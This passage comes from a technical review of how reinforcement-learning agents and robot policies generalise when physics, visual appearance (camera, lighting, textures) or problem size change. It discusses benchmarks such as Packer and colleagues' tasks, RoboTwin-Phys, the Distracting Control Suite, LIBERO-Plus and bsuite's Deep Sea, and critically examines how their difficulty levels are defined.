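A shorter rod falls faster but is easier to push back up. With half the default length, a small tilt from upright doubles in 2.5 steps instead of 3.6. When mass times length is below 0.4, the torque can lift the rod from any angle without swinging first, so the agent can always push a falling rod back up. At the default settings, it can do this only within about 24 degrees of upright. Beyond that, a rod that has stopped moving will fall, and the agent has to start swinging again.

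### Default, random and extreme physics

Packer and colleagues varied two or three physical settings in each of six tasks: CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar, Acrobot, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In MountainCar, the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill. Acrobot is a two-part pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, and Hopper is a one-legged robot. The settings included the force of a push, the mass of a car and the friction in a robot's joints.

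Each task had a default, a random and an extreme version. The random and extreme versions used new values in every episode, and the extreme values lay just outside the random range, on either side. HalfCheetah's torso density, for example, was 1,000 in the default version, 750–1,250 in the random version, and 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 in the extreme version. Agents trained for 15,000 episodes on one version and then played 1,000 test episodes on each of the three.

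The "default" score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default version. "Interpolation" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the success rates in three tests outside the training range: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

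With simple feedforward networks, A2C averaged 78.1% on the default measure, 76.6% on interpolation and 63.7% on extrapolation. PPO averaged 78.2%, 70.6% and 48.4% on the same measures. Training on varied physics therefore reduced A2C's performance only slightly, and in a few cases an agent trained on the random version did better on the default version than one trained on the default version itself.

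Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In CartPole, A2C scored 100% on interpolation and 93.6% on extrapolation, while in Hopper, PPO fell from 85.5% at the default settings to 39.7% on interpolation and 10.4% on extrapolation. The random version of CartPole used pole half-lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 and also varied force and mass, so A2C's 100% score means that one policy can balance all of these poles without being told which one it has.

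Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained at the default settings would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The drop in those agents' scores is therefore partly due to this design, and does not show how fragile they would be under a natural amount of variation. The extrapolation score amplifies the drop because it is a geometric mean, so a single success rate of zero makes the whole score zero. The comparison between algorithms is sounder, since all of them faced the same ranges.

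The "extreme" settings are not always harder, either. For Pendulum, the extreme version drew mass and length separately from 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5. In a quarter of cases both values are low, and the product of mass and length is nearly always below the threshold of 0.55, so one push gets the pendulum up. In the random version, mass and length are never below 0.75, so their product is at least 0.5625 and every pendulum needs at least one change of direction. Another half of the extreme pendulums have one high value and one low one. Their products lie between 0.63 and 1.13, so they are at most slightly harder to lift than the default pendulum.

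Only the last quarter, where mass and length are both high, is clearly harder, and some of its instances may be infeasible. To succeed, the agent had to keep the rod within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 steps, which leaves five seconds to get it there. With a mass and length of 1.5, swinging up from rest at the bottom takes about seven seconds even if the agent times every push well. Episodes begin at random angles, so the agent could still succeed from a start near the top.

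An agent trained on the default pendulum may still fail on the light, short ones. The same torque accelerates a rod with a mass and length of 0.5 eight times as much as the default rod, so an agent that has learned to push hard would swing it past the top. Such a failure would show poor transfer, even though the lighter, shorter pendulum may be easier to learn.

### One setting at a time

In the extreme version every setting changed at once, so we can't tell from the scores which one lowered them. Benjamins and colleagues trained an SAC agent on the default Pendulum and then varied one setting at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default value. The agent performed well under changes to the starting angle and starting speed. It did poorly at some values of gravity, length, the time step and the rod's maximum speed.

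Performance fell gradually as the rod became very short or very long, but it changed abruptly with maximum speed. The agent did badly when maximum speed was below 0.7 times the default and much better above that threshold.

Physics explains the sudden drop in performance. Pendulum's code caps the turning speed at 8 radians per second by default. Even with full torque, the default rod has to reach about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.65 times that cap, to get to the top. No policy can therefore swing the rod up from the bottom when the cap is 0.6 times its default, but it is possible at 0.7. Performance drops because most starting positions stop being feasible, not because the agent suddenly loses skill. Benjamins and colleagues warn that some settings lower the best possible return and that extreme ones can make the task impossible.

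Very short rods, by contrast, are feasible, because one push lifts them. SAC scored poorly on them because it had learned to control a rod that responded far less to each push. A fixed-policy test can therefore produce similarly low scores whether the task is infeasible or the policy fails to transfer to a feasible one, and only a calculation or a retrained agent can distinguish the two cases.

Benjamins and colleagues tested how much performance a single policy loses when it must cover many settings. They sampled 64 pole half-lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 in CartPole, then trained one general C51 agent on all of them and a specialist on each. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. The gap was smaller in a similar test with Pendulum lengths from 1 to 2.2.

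The specialists were used to approximate the best possible policy, so the gap between their performance and the general agent's approximates the general agent's regret. But Packer and colleagues' A2C agents succeeded every time over the same range of pole lengths. The loss in CartPole seems to come from how C51 learned, because a single policy can do well across that range.

Telling the agent the value of the setting helped in some tasks. A simulated walker in a fluid of varying thickness learned faster and reached a higher score when its observations included the value. In Pendulum with varying lengths, including it made no meaningful difference to the average score. An agent can sometimes do without the value, either by working out the physics from how its body responds or by using a policy that works well enough for every value. The extra input also gives the network more to learn.

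### Changing the physics engine

The choice of physics engine is also a categorical setting. MuJoCo, Bullet and Brax all simulate rigid bodies, but they calculate contact between surfaces differently, so a friction coefficient of 0.8 may not produce the same amount of slipping in each. Switching engines can therefore change how a robot runs even if the numbers in its model file stay the same.

Packer and colleagues used the HalfCheetah and Hopper from Roboschool, a free OpenAI package that used Bullet, instead of the standard MuJoCo versions. Reward rules can also differ between such packages, and Packer and colleagues note that these differences are often hard to find in the code. A change in score after switching packages may therefore come from how contacts are simulated, the reward or both. Even within one suite, algorithm rankings can differ between versions of Hopper.

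Packer and colleagues did not move trained agents between engines, so their results don't show how large the effect is. The CARL tests on Pendulum give a hint, since changing the time step reduced the trained agent's score even though mass, length and gravity stayed the same. But the time step in Pendulum also sets how often the agent acts, so numerical accuracy alone doesn't explain the lower score.

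### RoboTwin-Phys: 13 settings and five robot models

All of these experiments used small networks and simple bodies. In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five much larger models on 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls, opening a microwave and hitting a block with a hammer. Two are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The other three are world-action models, which both choose actions and predict how the scene will develop. Both kinds learn largely from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but a fixed-policy test works the same way for them.

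The tasks come from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that already varied the appearance and layout of scenes. Zhang and colleagues added 13 attributes, some of which share a row in the table. The software draws a value for each attribute at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end.

| Attribute | Range |
|---|---|
| Object mass | 0.125 to 4 times the default |
| Centre of mass | Up to 1.5 cm off, separately in each of three directions |
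| Object size | 0.85 to 1.05 times the default |
| Friction | 0.01 to 1.25 |
| Bounciness | 0 to 0.5 |
| Damping in the joints of objects, such as drawers and doors | 0 to 25 |
| Damping in the robot's arm and gripper | 0.5 to 3 times the default |
| Steady sideways force | Up to a tenth of the object's weight |
| Table tilt | 0 to 2 degrees |
| Table height | Up to 8 cm lower |
| Camera distance and angle | Shifts of up to 10 cm or turns of up to 10 degrees |

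Nine of the tasks have their own, mostly narrower, ranges because some combinations would make no physical sense. For example, the hammer is so slender that a shift of 1.5 cm could put its centre of mass outside the hammer.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that every instance was feasible. An expert planner, a program that works out the robot's movements, first attempted each task under the sampled conditions, and they left out any instance where it failed. This avoids the problem with the heaviest pendulums, where an agent may fail because the task is impossible. However, the check may discard instances that a better policy could solve, and it does not guarantee that a model can succeed without knowing the friction or mass in advance.

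Each model then attempted every task 100 times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | No variation | Appearance and layout varied | The 13 attributes varied as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Motus | 88.7 | 87.0 | 39.6 |
| FACT | 88.4 | 86.6 | 39.1 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 31.6 |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7 | 92.8 | 37.8 |

Changes in appearance and layout lowered the models' scores by 0.1 to 6 percentage points. Adding the 13 attributes lowered them by another 45 to 55 points and changed the ranking, with Galaxea-VLA falling from first place to fourth. Zhang and colleagues ran only the last of the three tests and took the other figures from published results, so small differences in procedure may have contributed to the drops, but they are unlikely to explain drops this large in all five models.

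Physics may not have caused the whole drop. Camera position affects what the robot sees but not how objects move. Table height, table tilt and object size change the geometry of the scene, so a movement that used to end at the object may now end above or beside it. All of these varied together with mass, friction and damping. The results therefore show that the models perform poorly when the 13 attributes vary together, but not how much of the drop is due to physical properties such as mass, friction and damping.

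The scores for individual tasks suggest that vision and geometry played a part. Clicking a bell depends little on the bell's mass or friction, yet success rates were only 23% to 62%. A shifted camera or a lowered table could easily make a robot miss the bell, although extra damping in the arm might too. The models did best at grabbing a roller (65% to 91%) and shaking a bottle sideways (69% to 76%), and worst at tasks such as hitting a block with a hammer (8% to 17%).

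Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to contact, stability and the distribution of mass. But hammering also requires accurate aim, and the hammer's centre of mass moved by no more than 2 mm. Their software can vary physical attributes separately from appearance and layout. Varying only mass, friction, bounciness and damping, with the camera and table fixed, would show how much of the 45 to 55 points these properties account for.

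The team also released more than 5,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with the values of all 13 attributes. Developers can use them to train models on varied physics or to estimate the physics from observations. None of the published scores come from a model trained this way, so they measure transfer to the new conditions, not how hard those conditions are to learn.

### Training agents for changing physics

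The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, which draws new physical values for every training episode, as in the random version of Packer and colleagues' tasks. Two methods from 2016 and 2017 concentrate training on difficult cases.

EPOpt, from 2016, plays many episodes with random physics and learns only from those with the lowest returns. In Packer and colleagues' version, the agent played 100 episodes at a time and learned only from the worst ten, after an initial period of learning from all of them. Combined with PPO, EPOpt raised average interpolation from 70.6% to 85.2% and extrapolation from 48.4% to 59.3%. It nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score in Hopper and also helped in Pendulum and HalfCheetah, the other two tasks with continuous actions, but it did worse than plain PPO in the other three tasks. Combined with A2C, it mostly failed to learn even the default tasks.

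Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, which was true of most of the combinations they tried. However, a specialised combination, EPOpt with PPO, had the highest interpolation score. Plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score, 63.7%.

EPOpt's focus on the worst tenth of the episodes can also be a weakness. If those episodes are infeasible, like the ones with the heaviest pendulums, the agent can learn little from them.

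Adversarial training, introduced in 2017, replaces random variation with a second agent that learns to apply limited forces to the robot where they do the most harm. The two agents train against each other. In the Hopper experiments in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the opponent could push the robot's foot with a force of up to 5 newtons. This limit is also a difficulty setting, because the robot can't learn if the opponent is too strong.

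RobustRLlib collects 17 such robust methods and six standard ones and tests them under the same conditions. It builds on Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark that can disturb observations, actions, physics and rewards. According to Chen and colleagues, Robust-Gymnasium evaluated four robust algorithms and did not cover delays between sensing and acting.

The main comparison tested 14 robust and six standard methods on running, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks under 220 altered conditions. Chen and colleagues grouped the conditions into four levels by their distance from the default. For Hopper, the first level set gravity, body size or motor strength to 0.9 or 1.1 times the default, and the fourth set it to 0.6 or 1.4 times. Both groups of methods did worse as the changes grew. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a strong one, the robust methods led the standard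 ones by 10.3 points at the first level and by 5.1 at the fourth.

The lead may shrink partly because training covered a narrow range of physics. In the running tasks, domain randomisation drew values from 0.9 to 1.1 times the default, so only the first level lay within the range those agents had experienced. The levels also measure distance from the default physics, not difficulty. Like the extreme pendulums, a level can include both weaker and stronger motors, or both higher and lower gravity.

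Part of the lead comes from the standard algorithms that the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues compared each robust method with its underlying algorithm. Methods that learn by interacting with the task gained 5.5 to 6.6 points over those algorithms, while methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data gained between −0.1 and 3.8. Recorded data may contain few examples of unusual physics, which would limit what a robust method can learn from them.

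Methods that were robust to one kind of change were often not robust to another. Among the interactive methods, SAC with domain randomisation did best both when the physics changed and when actions arrived late, although it was not trained to handle delays. A version of PPO trained against misleading observations did best when observations or actions were disturbed.

A policy with a high success rate can also exceed safety limits. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physics, PPO with domain randomisation succeeded 99.6% of the time but never kept the strain at the arm's joints within the limit. A method designed for safety succeeded equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

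Chen and colleagues also compared physics with other kinds of change. In Hopper and in Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, altered physics reduced the scores of two of the strongest methods more than delays or noisy sensors did. But the ranges of the changes differed greatly. In Pusher, the masses of the arm's parts varied from 0.03 to 32 times the default and the damping in its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times, while the target moved by 25 cm. Narrower ranges for the physics might well have changed which kind of change reduced scores most.

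The order changed when the team tested π0.5, one of the models from RoboTwin-Phys, after further training on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance at the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Gravity is only one physical setting, and a small battery in a firm grip may behave much the same whatever it weighs. Friction could matter far more with a slippery bottle.

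## Changing the appearance: textures, lighting and camera

Repainting a robot or moving the camera changes what the agent sees but not the task. In the notation of Markov decision processes, the transition function P and the reward function R stay the same, and the setting c affects only the function that turns a state into an image, o = f(s, c). The best action in each state is therefore the same at every setting. If an agent balances a pole under white light but drops it under yellow light, the error is in how it interpreted the image, because the pole's physics have not changed. If it drops a shorter pole, it may have interpreted the image correctly but pushed at the wrong moment.

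This reasoning holds only if the picture still contains what the agent needs. Suppose a robot arm has to grasp a cup, but the arm hides the cup from the new camera angle. The picture is then the same whether the cup is on the left or the right, so an agent that sees only that picture must act the same way in both cases. The best policy may be to move the arm aside first, and it may succeed less often than the best policy when the cup is visible. Lighting can remove information too, since a blue block looks the same as a black one under pure red light. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), which trains a robot policy to work from many viewpoints, attributes most of the policy's remaining failures to objects at the edge of the picture, objects hidden by the robot, and movements beyond the arm's reach.

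### Random textures as a training method

Researchers randomised simulated images to train robots before they used the same technique to test them. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed completely randomising every part of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the realistic parts.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single picture. They used only simulated pictures and then tested the network on real ones. For each training picture, they randomised:

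- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, using plain colours, gradients and checks
- the number, position and direction of the lights, and how shiny their reflections looked
- the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, its angle by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and its field of view by up to 5%
- the number and shape of other objects on the table, from none to ten
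- the amount of noise in the picture.

The pictures looked nothing like a real room. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would handle images of the real world as one more variation.

The test set had 480 webcam pictures, 60 for each of eight geometric shapes. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. Using the network's estimates and standard motion-planning software, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

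The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Removing camera randomisation raised the error for an object alone on the table from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, and removing other objects from the training pictures raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The webcam stayed in one place throughout, so the results do not show how accurate the network would be with a moving camera.

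### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, turned similar variations into a test. They started from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo tasks with scores from 0 to 1,000, and chose six tasks in which the agent sees only pictures. They left the physics alone and added three kinds of distraction, each with an intensity β from 0 to 1:

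- **Colour.** Each body's red, green and blue values shift by a random amount of up to β.
- **Camera.** The camera can move around the scene, rise and roll by up to 90β degrees each. Its distance varies from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, that means up to 18 degrees and between 0.9 and 1.3 times the distance.
- **Background.** Scenes from real videos replace the plain background. The designer can set the number of videos, up to 60, or use β to blend a video with the original background.

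The distractions change only between episodes in the static version, while in the dynamic version the colours drift, the camera moves and the video plays during the episode.

Stone and colleagues compared SAC with QT-Opt, a method developed for robot grasping that learns the value of each action. They trained each method with and without random cropping, which trims each training picture at a slightly different place. All agents trained for 500,000 steps.

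The first experiment tested fixed policies, trained on clean images, against one kind of distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score at an intensity of 0.6 for colour, 0.2 for camera and below 0.1 for background.

The second experiment was a retraining sweep, with distractions in both training and testing. Scores still fell as the intensity rose, so a change of appearance can make a task harder to learn even though the best action in each state stays the same. Compared with the first experiment, training on the distractions helped with the camera and especially with backgrounds, but barely with colour. Adding more training videos lowered scores on those videos, while scores on new videos rose at first and then levelled off.

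The last experiment combined all three distractions. The easy version used four videos and an intensity of 0.1 for colour and camera, and the medium version used eight videos and an intensity of 0.2. The table shows average scores over the six tasks. "Cropping" means one random crop per picture.

| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
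| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

In the medium dynamic version, the agents scored barely more than agents whose camera faced backwards and showed nothing useful. The two methods with cropping scored about the same on clean pictures, but QT-Opt scored clearly higher in the easy static version.

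The distractions also lowered the score more together than their separate effects would predict. In the medium dynamic version, QT-Opt with cropping kept 52% of its score with camera changes alone, 91% with colour changes alone and 83% with background changes alone. If these effects were independent, the agent would have kept 39% of its score with all three combined (the product of the three figures), but it kept only 13%.

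Later algorithms have improved on these 2021 results. Research on the problem continued, and *DMC-VB* provides recorded data from the same control suite for training and testing agents under visual distractions.

### Camera and lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs fixed-policy tests on vision-language-action models. In the original LIBERO benchmark, a simulated robot arm carries out written instructions, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. LIBERO-Plus adds 10,030 variants with seven kinds of change, including camera and lighting. The camera moves to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance, swings 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees. The light changes in colour, direction or shininess, or the shadows disappear. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the models.

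| Model | Original scenes | Camera changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Much of OpenVLA-OFT's robustness comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which is not moved when the main camera is. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in both training and testing for this reason, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results.

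In results from 2026, camera changes again do more harm than lighting changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 60.9% success with camera changes and 86.8% with lighting changes, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 65.7% and 94.9% for another model. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses 78.8 points with camera changes and 1.6 with lighting changes. RoboTwin-Phys grouped camera position with the physical attributes, which may partly explain why its appearance changes did so little harm. But *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty. A 75-degree camera swing is a large change, and nobody has defined a lighting change of the same size.

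LIBERO-Plus also unintentionally appended the settings of each change, such as camera values, to 84.7% of the instructions, as Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. Removing this text raised the success rates of two small models, both versions of SmolVLA, by up to 51.7 points. The success rates of the other eight models they tested changed by at most 8.2 points, too little to explain most of the camera losses in the table.

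Camera shifts also lower success rates on real robots. In *OC-VLA++* (2026), moving a real camera by 30.5 cm and turning it by 23.4 degrees reduced the average success rate of an earlier policy from 68.3% to 40.8%. The paper's new policy, trained on paired views of the same scene, fell from 68.3% to 48.3%.

### Redrawing the picture from the old viewpoint

In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the camera failures come from perception. They used the simulator's exact depths and camera positions to redraw each picture as it would have looked from the original camera, then gave the result to the unchanged policy. On one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 79.7% to 90.4%, and it rose from 35.5% to 82.9% under the largest camera shifts. With the camera moved, the policy had started in roughly the right direction, but the size of its movements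 was off by 17–28%. Redrawing the picture reduced that error to 3–10%.

A real robot has no simulator to supply the depths and the camera's new position, so Lyu and colleagues also built a version that estimates them from the picture itself. It needs one reference picture from the old viewpoint, and it uses the robot's joint readings to draw the moving arm. Across all 1,599 camera variants, this version raised π0.5's success rate from 76.5% to 95.1%.

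The moved camera captured on average only 70% of the old view, and the reference picture filled in most of the rest. The missing part of the view therefore seldom mattered for π0.5, and most of its failures came from not using available information.

### Equal steps in a setting, unequal steps in difficulty

An object's area in the picture shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. Moving the camera to 1.5 times its original distance removes 56% of the object's pixels. Moving it the same amount again, to twice the original distance, removes only another 19% of the original number. Other changes have thresholds. For example, turning the camera further may make no difference until the object leaves the picture.

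In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved the camera before the start of 1,000 episodes, some of which already contained other changes. The X-VLA model's success rate was 68.2% with the camera in its original position, 36.0% after a quarter of the full shift and 1.3% after the full shift, so the first quarter caused nearly half the loss. The full shift reduced the success rate of a second model, π0.5, from 79.5% to 51.3%, but that of a third, HiMem-WAM, only from 72.5% to 68.8%, so the difficulty of a given camera shift depends on the policy.

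The intensity scale in the Distracting Control Suite sets the largest possible change, and each episode draws a value below that limit. The average score can therefore fall gradually as intensity rises, even if the agent fails abruptly beyond a certain change. Suppose only one camera angle varied, and an agent played perfectly up to 9 degrees and scored nothing beyond that. At an intensity of 0.2, where the limit is 18 degrees, about half the episodes would fall on each side of 9 degrees, and the agent would keep about half its score. An intensity of 0.2 also does not mean the same thing for colour as for the camera.

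Fei and colleagues avoided the problem of units by sorting their variants into five levels according to how often four models succeeded on them. These levels track difficulty only for policies with weaknesses similar to those of the four models. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 55.6% of the level 5 camera variants, and in 92.6% once the software had restored the old viewpoint. A decline in success from level 1 to level 5 is also partly built in, because variants were placed in level 5 when earlier models failed on them.

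### Training on the test's own changes

A policy can do well on a visual test because its training included the same changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations containing the kinds of change used in LIBERO-Plus, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Lyu and colleagues then tested a model trained on these demonstrations under other camera changes. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of the ordinary model.

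| Camera change | Ordinary OpenVLA-OFT | Trained on LIBERO-Plus changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 62.5 | 95.7 |
| Random positions near the original | 83.8 | 91.2 |
| Swing around the scene, long tasks | 33.7 | 68.2 |
| Swing around the scene, other tasks | 62.0 | 84.2 |
| Drift during the task | 56.0 | 76.5 |
| Wider or narrower lens | 80.2 | 83.0 |

The training helped with every kind of change, so the model did not merely memorise the test's viewpoints. But in the other rows the model still scores 5 to 28 points lower than with an unmoved camera, although the LIBERO-Plus score alone suggests that camera changes are almost solved.

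Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, can also make training overlap with the test, though the overlap is harder to notice. Random cropping shifts the whole image by a few pixels, much as a slight turn of the camera would. Random recolouring resembles the colour distraction in Stone and colleagues' suite. An agent trained with either has already practised part of the test, so a comparison between two algorithms should use the same augmentation for both.

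In Stone and colleagues' results, however, cropping seems to have helped mainly with learning the task. In the easy static version, QT-Opt kept 39% of its clean score with cropping and 40% without it, while SAC kept 22% with cropping and 35% without it. The agents without cropping had such low clean scores that these percentages may overstate their robustness. Cropping cannot simulate a camera that rolls or circles the scene, and it does not prepare an agent for a new background.

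Wider variation in training can also reduce performance. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) trained six policies for a four-legged robot that relies partly on a separate, remote camera. It trained each policy with a different limit on how far that camera could move, from 0 to 50 cm, then tested all six over a range of displacements. Training with limits of 40 cm or more slightly lowered the best performance and made results more variable. Testing every policy at every displacement shows this trade-off, whereas a single test range would favour whichever policy had trained on a similar range.

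## Changing the size: longer tasks and larger inputs

A larger problem size usually makes a task longer, which a heavier robot or a dimmer scene doesn't, and often enlarges the input and the choice of actions too. Two suites let researchers adjust such sizes directly. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks that each target an ability such as exploration or memory. *Jumanji* (Bonnet, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced 22 puzzles and planning problems, such as packing boxes into a container or solving a Rubik's Cube.

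### What grows with the size

The table shows how five changes of size in these suites affect the task.

| Change in size | Input | Choices at each step | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, width 10 to 50 | 100 to 2,500 numbers | 2 | 10 to 50 |
| Memory length, 10 to 50 steps | 2 numbers | 2 | 10 to 50 |
| Bin packing, 10 to 30 items | 10 items and 15 spaces to 30 items and 50 spaces | 150 to 1,500 | About 10 to 30 |
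| Rubik's Cube, 3 to 7 scrambling turns | 54 stickers | 18 | At most 3 to at most 7 |
| Rubik's Cube, 3×3 to 4×4, with 3 scrambling turns | 54 to 96 stickers | 18 to 36 | At most 3 |

In Deep Sea, a grid task, enlarging the grid adds states and delays the reward. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) calculates that the agent can reach d(d+1)/2 squares in a grid of depth d, so the number of states rises from 55 at depth 10 to 1,275 at depth 50. The delay between the first decision and the reward grows from 10 steps to 50.

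An agent that solves the small grid may fail on the large one for several reasons, and the score is the same for each. It may never have found the reward, or it may have found it but failed to connect it with decisions made 50 steps earlier. Its network may also have been too small for 2,500 inputs.

### Running one network at several sizes

A policy trained at one size often can't be tested at another without further training, because its network can't accept the new input. Each unit in the first layer of a simple feedforward network has a separate weight for every input. With 20 units, the first layer has 2,000 weights for a Deep Sea grid of width 10 and 50,000 for one of width 50. An experimenter could pad the small grid with zeros to match the size of the large one, but the weights for the extra squares would get no useful training until the agent played on a larger grid.

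bsuite can also resize its observations by linear interpolation, so that a network built for Atari will accept them. This fixes the shape of the input but can destroy information. Deep Sea marks the agent's position with a single 1 in a grid of zeros, and shrinking a 50×50 grid to 10×10 can blur that 1 or lose it altogether.

Networks that reuse the same weights adapt more easily to changes in size. A recurrent network processes one observation at a time and carries a memory forward, so it can run for any number of steps, as in Gym's copying tasks. A convolutional network slides a small filter across a picture of any width, although it often ends in a layer that takes a fixed number of inputs. A transformer compares every item in a list with every other item and can take lists of different lengths.

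The output of the network that Bonnet and colleagues use for bin packing can also vary in size, because the network scores every pair of an item and an empty space. Their transformer for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, also ignores the order in which the cities are listed. Twenty cities can be listed in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so a network that had to learn each order separately could not feasibly learn them all. Their network for the Rubik's Cube, by contrast, takes all the stickers as one flat list and therefore works for only one size of cube.

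A retraining sweep avoids the problem by building a new network for each size. But then the network changes along with the task, and the experimenter has to decide whether to enlarge its hidden layers too.

### Deep Sea

In Deep Sea, a diver starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid. Each step takes the diver down one row and one column to the left or right, and the episode ends after N steps. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. A diver who moves right at every step finds a treasure worth 1, for a total return of 0.99. A single move to the left puts the treasure out of reach for the rest of the episode.

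The agent has two actions, and which one moves it right is chosen randomly for each square but stays the same in every episode. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) explains that this prevents an agent from succeeding by repeating one action.

An agent that acts at random moves right N times in a row with probability 2^−N. Its chance of finding the treasure at least once in 10,000 episodes is therefore

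1 − (1 − 2^−N)^10,000.

This is over 99.9% at N = 10, about 46% at N = 14, about 1% at N = 20 and roughly one in 110 billion at N = 50.

A more systematic agent would solve the task easily. If the diver always heads for the right-hand edge and remembers what each action did, each failed episode reveals the correct action for one more square on the diagonal. The diver therefore reaches the treasure after at most N failures. The exponential difficulty comes from varying one move at a time without a plan for the whole episode.

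Osband and colleagues ran agents for 10,000 episodes at each even width N from 10 to 50. A run passes if its average regret drops below 0.9 in fewer than 2^N episodes, and the overall score is the percentage of runs that pass. An agent that never finds the treasure has a regret of about 0.99 per episode, so a passing agent must find it in roughly 9% of episodes. From N = 14 upwards, 2^N exceeds 10,000, so the 10,000-episode run length is the stricter limit.

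DQN and A2C scored poorly, and only Bootstrapped DQN scaled well to the larger grids. bsuite's DQN explores only by taking a random action 5% of the time. Until it finds the treasure, the only rewards it receives are small penalties for moving right, so it learns to move left. Bootstrapped DQN trains several networks on different samples of its experience, picks one at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Each network also contains a fixed random component, so the networks give different value estimates for squares the agent hasn't visited. If the agent picks a network that overestimates the value of the squares on the right, it heads that way for the whole episode.

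Following one network throughout each episode seems to be essential for scaling to longer tasks. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which introduced the method, tested it on a chain of states of adjustable length. A variant that picked a new network at every step did not scale to long chains, and neither did one that combined all the networks' outputs.

Osband and colleagues compared agents with 1, 3, 10 and 30 networks. Those with fewer than ten could not solve large Deep Sea grids, and 30 worked little better than ten.

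### Finding the treasure and returning to it

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) recorded both whether agents ever found the treasure and how often they reached it towards the end of training. Each algorithm had 15 runs of about 12,000 episodes at each width. For comparison, a random policy played 100 runs of the same length.

| Width | Random runs that found it | A2C runs that found it | A2C's final success | DQN runs that found it | DQN's final success |
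|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 15 | 89% | 13 of 15 | 74% |
| 14 | 75 of 100 | 12 of 15 | 0% | 5 of 15 | 8% |
| 16 | 32 of 100 | 5 of 15 | 0% | 3 of 15 | 0% |

At width 14, most A2C runs found the treasure but failed to learn how to reach it again. A2C normally learns from each batch of experience once and then discards it, so one success among thousands of failures may barely change the policy. DQN stores its experience and can learn from a success many times, but it found the treasure much less often than random play did, perhaps because it had learned from the penalties to go left.

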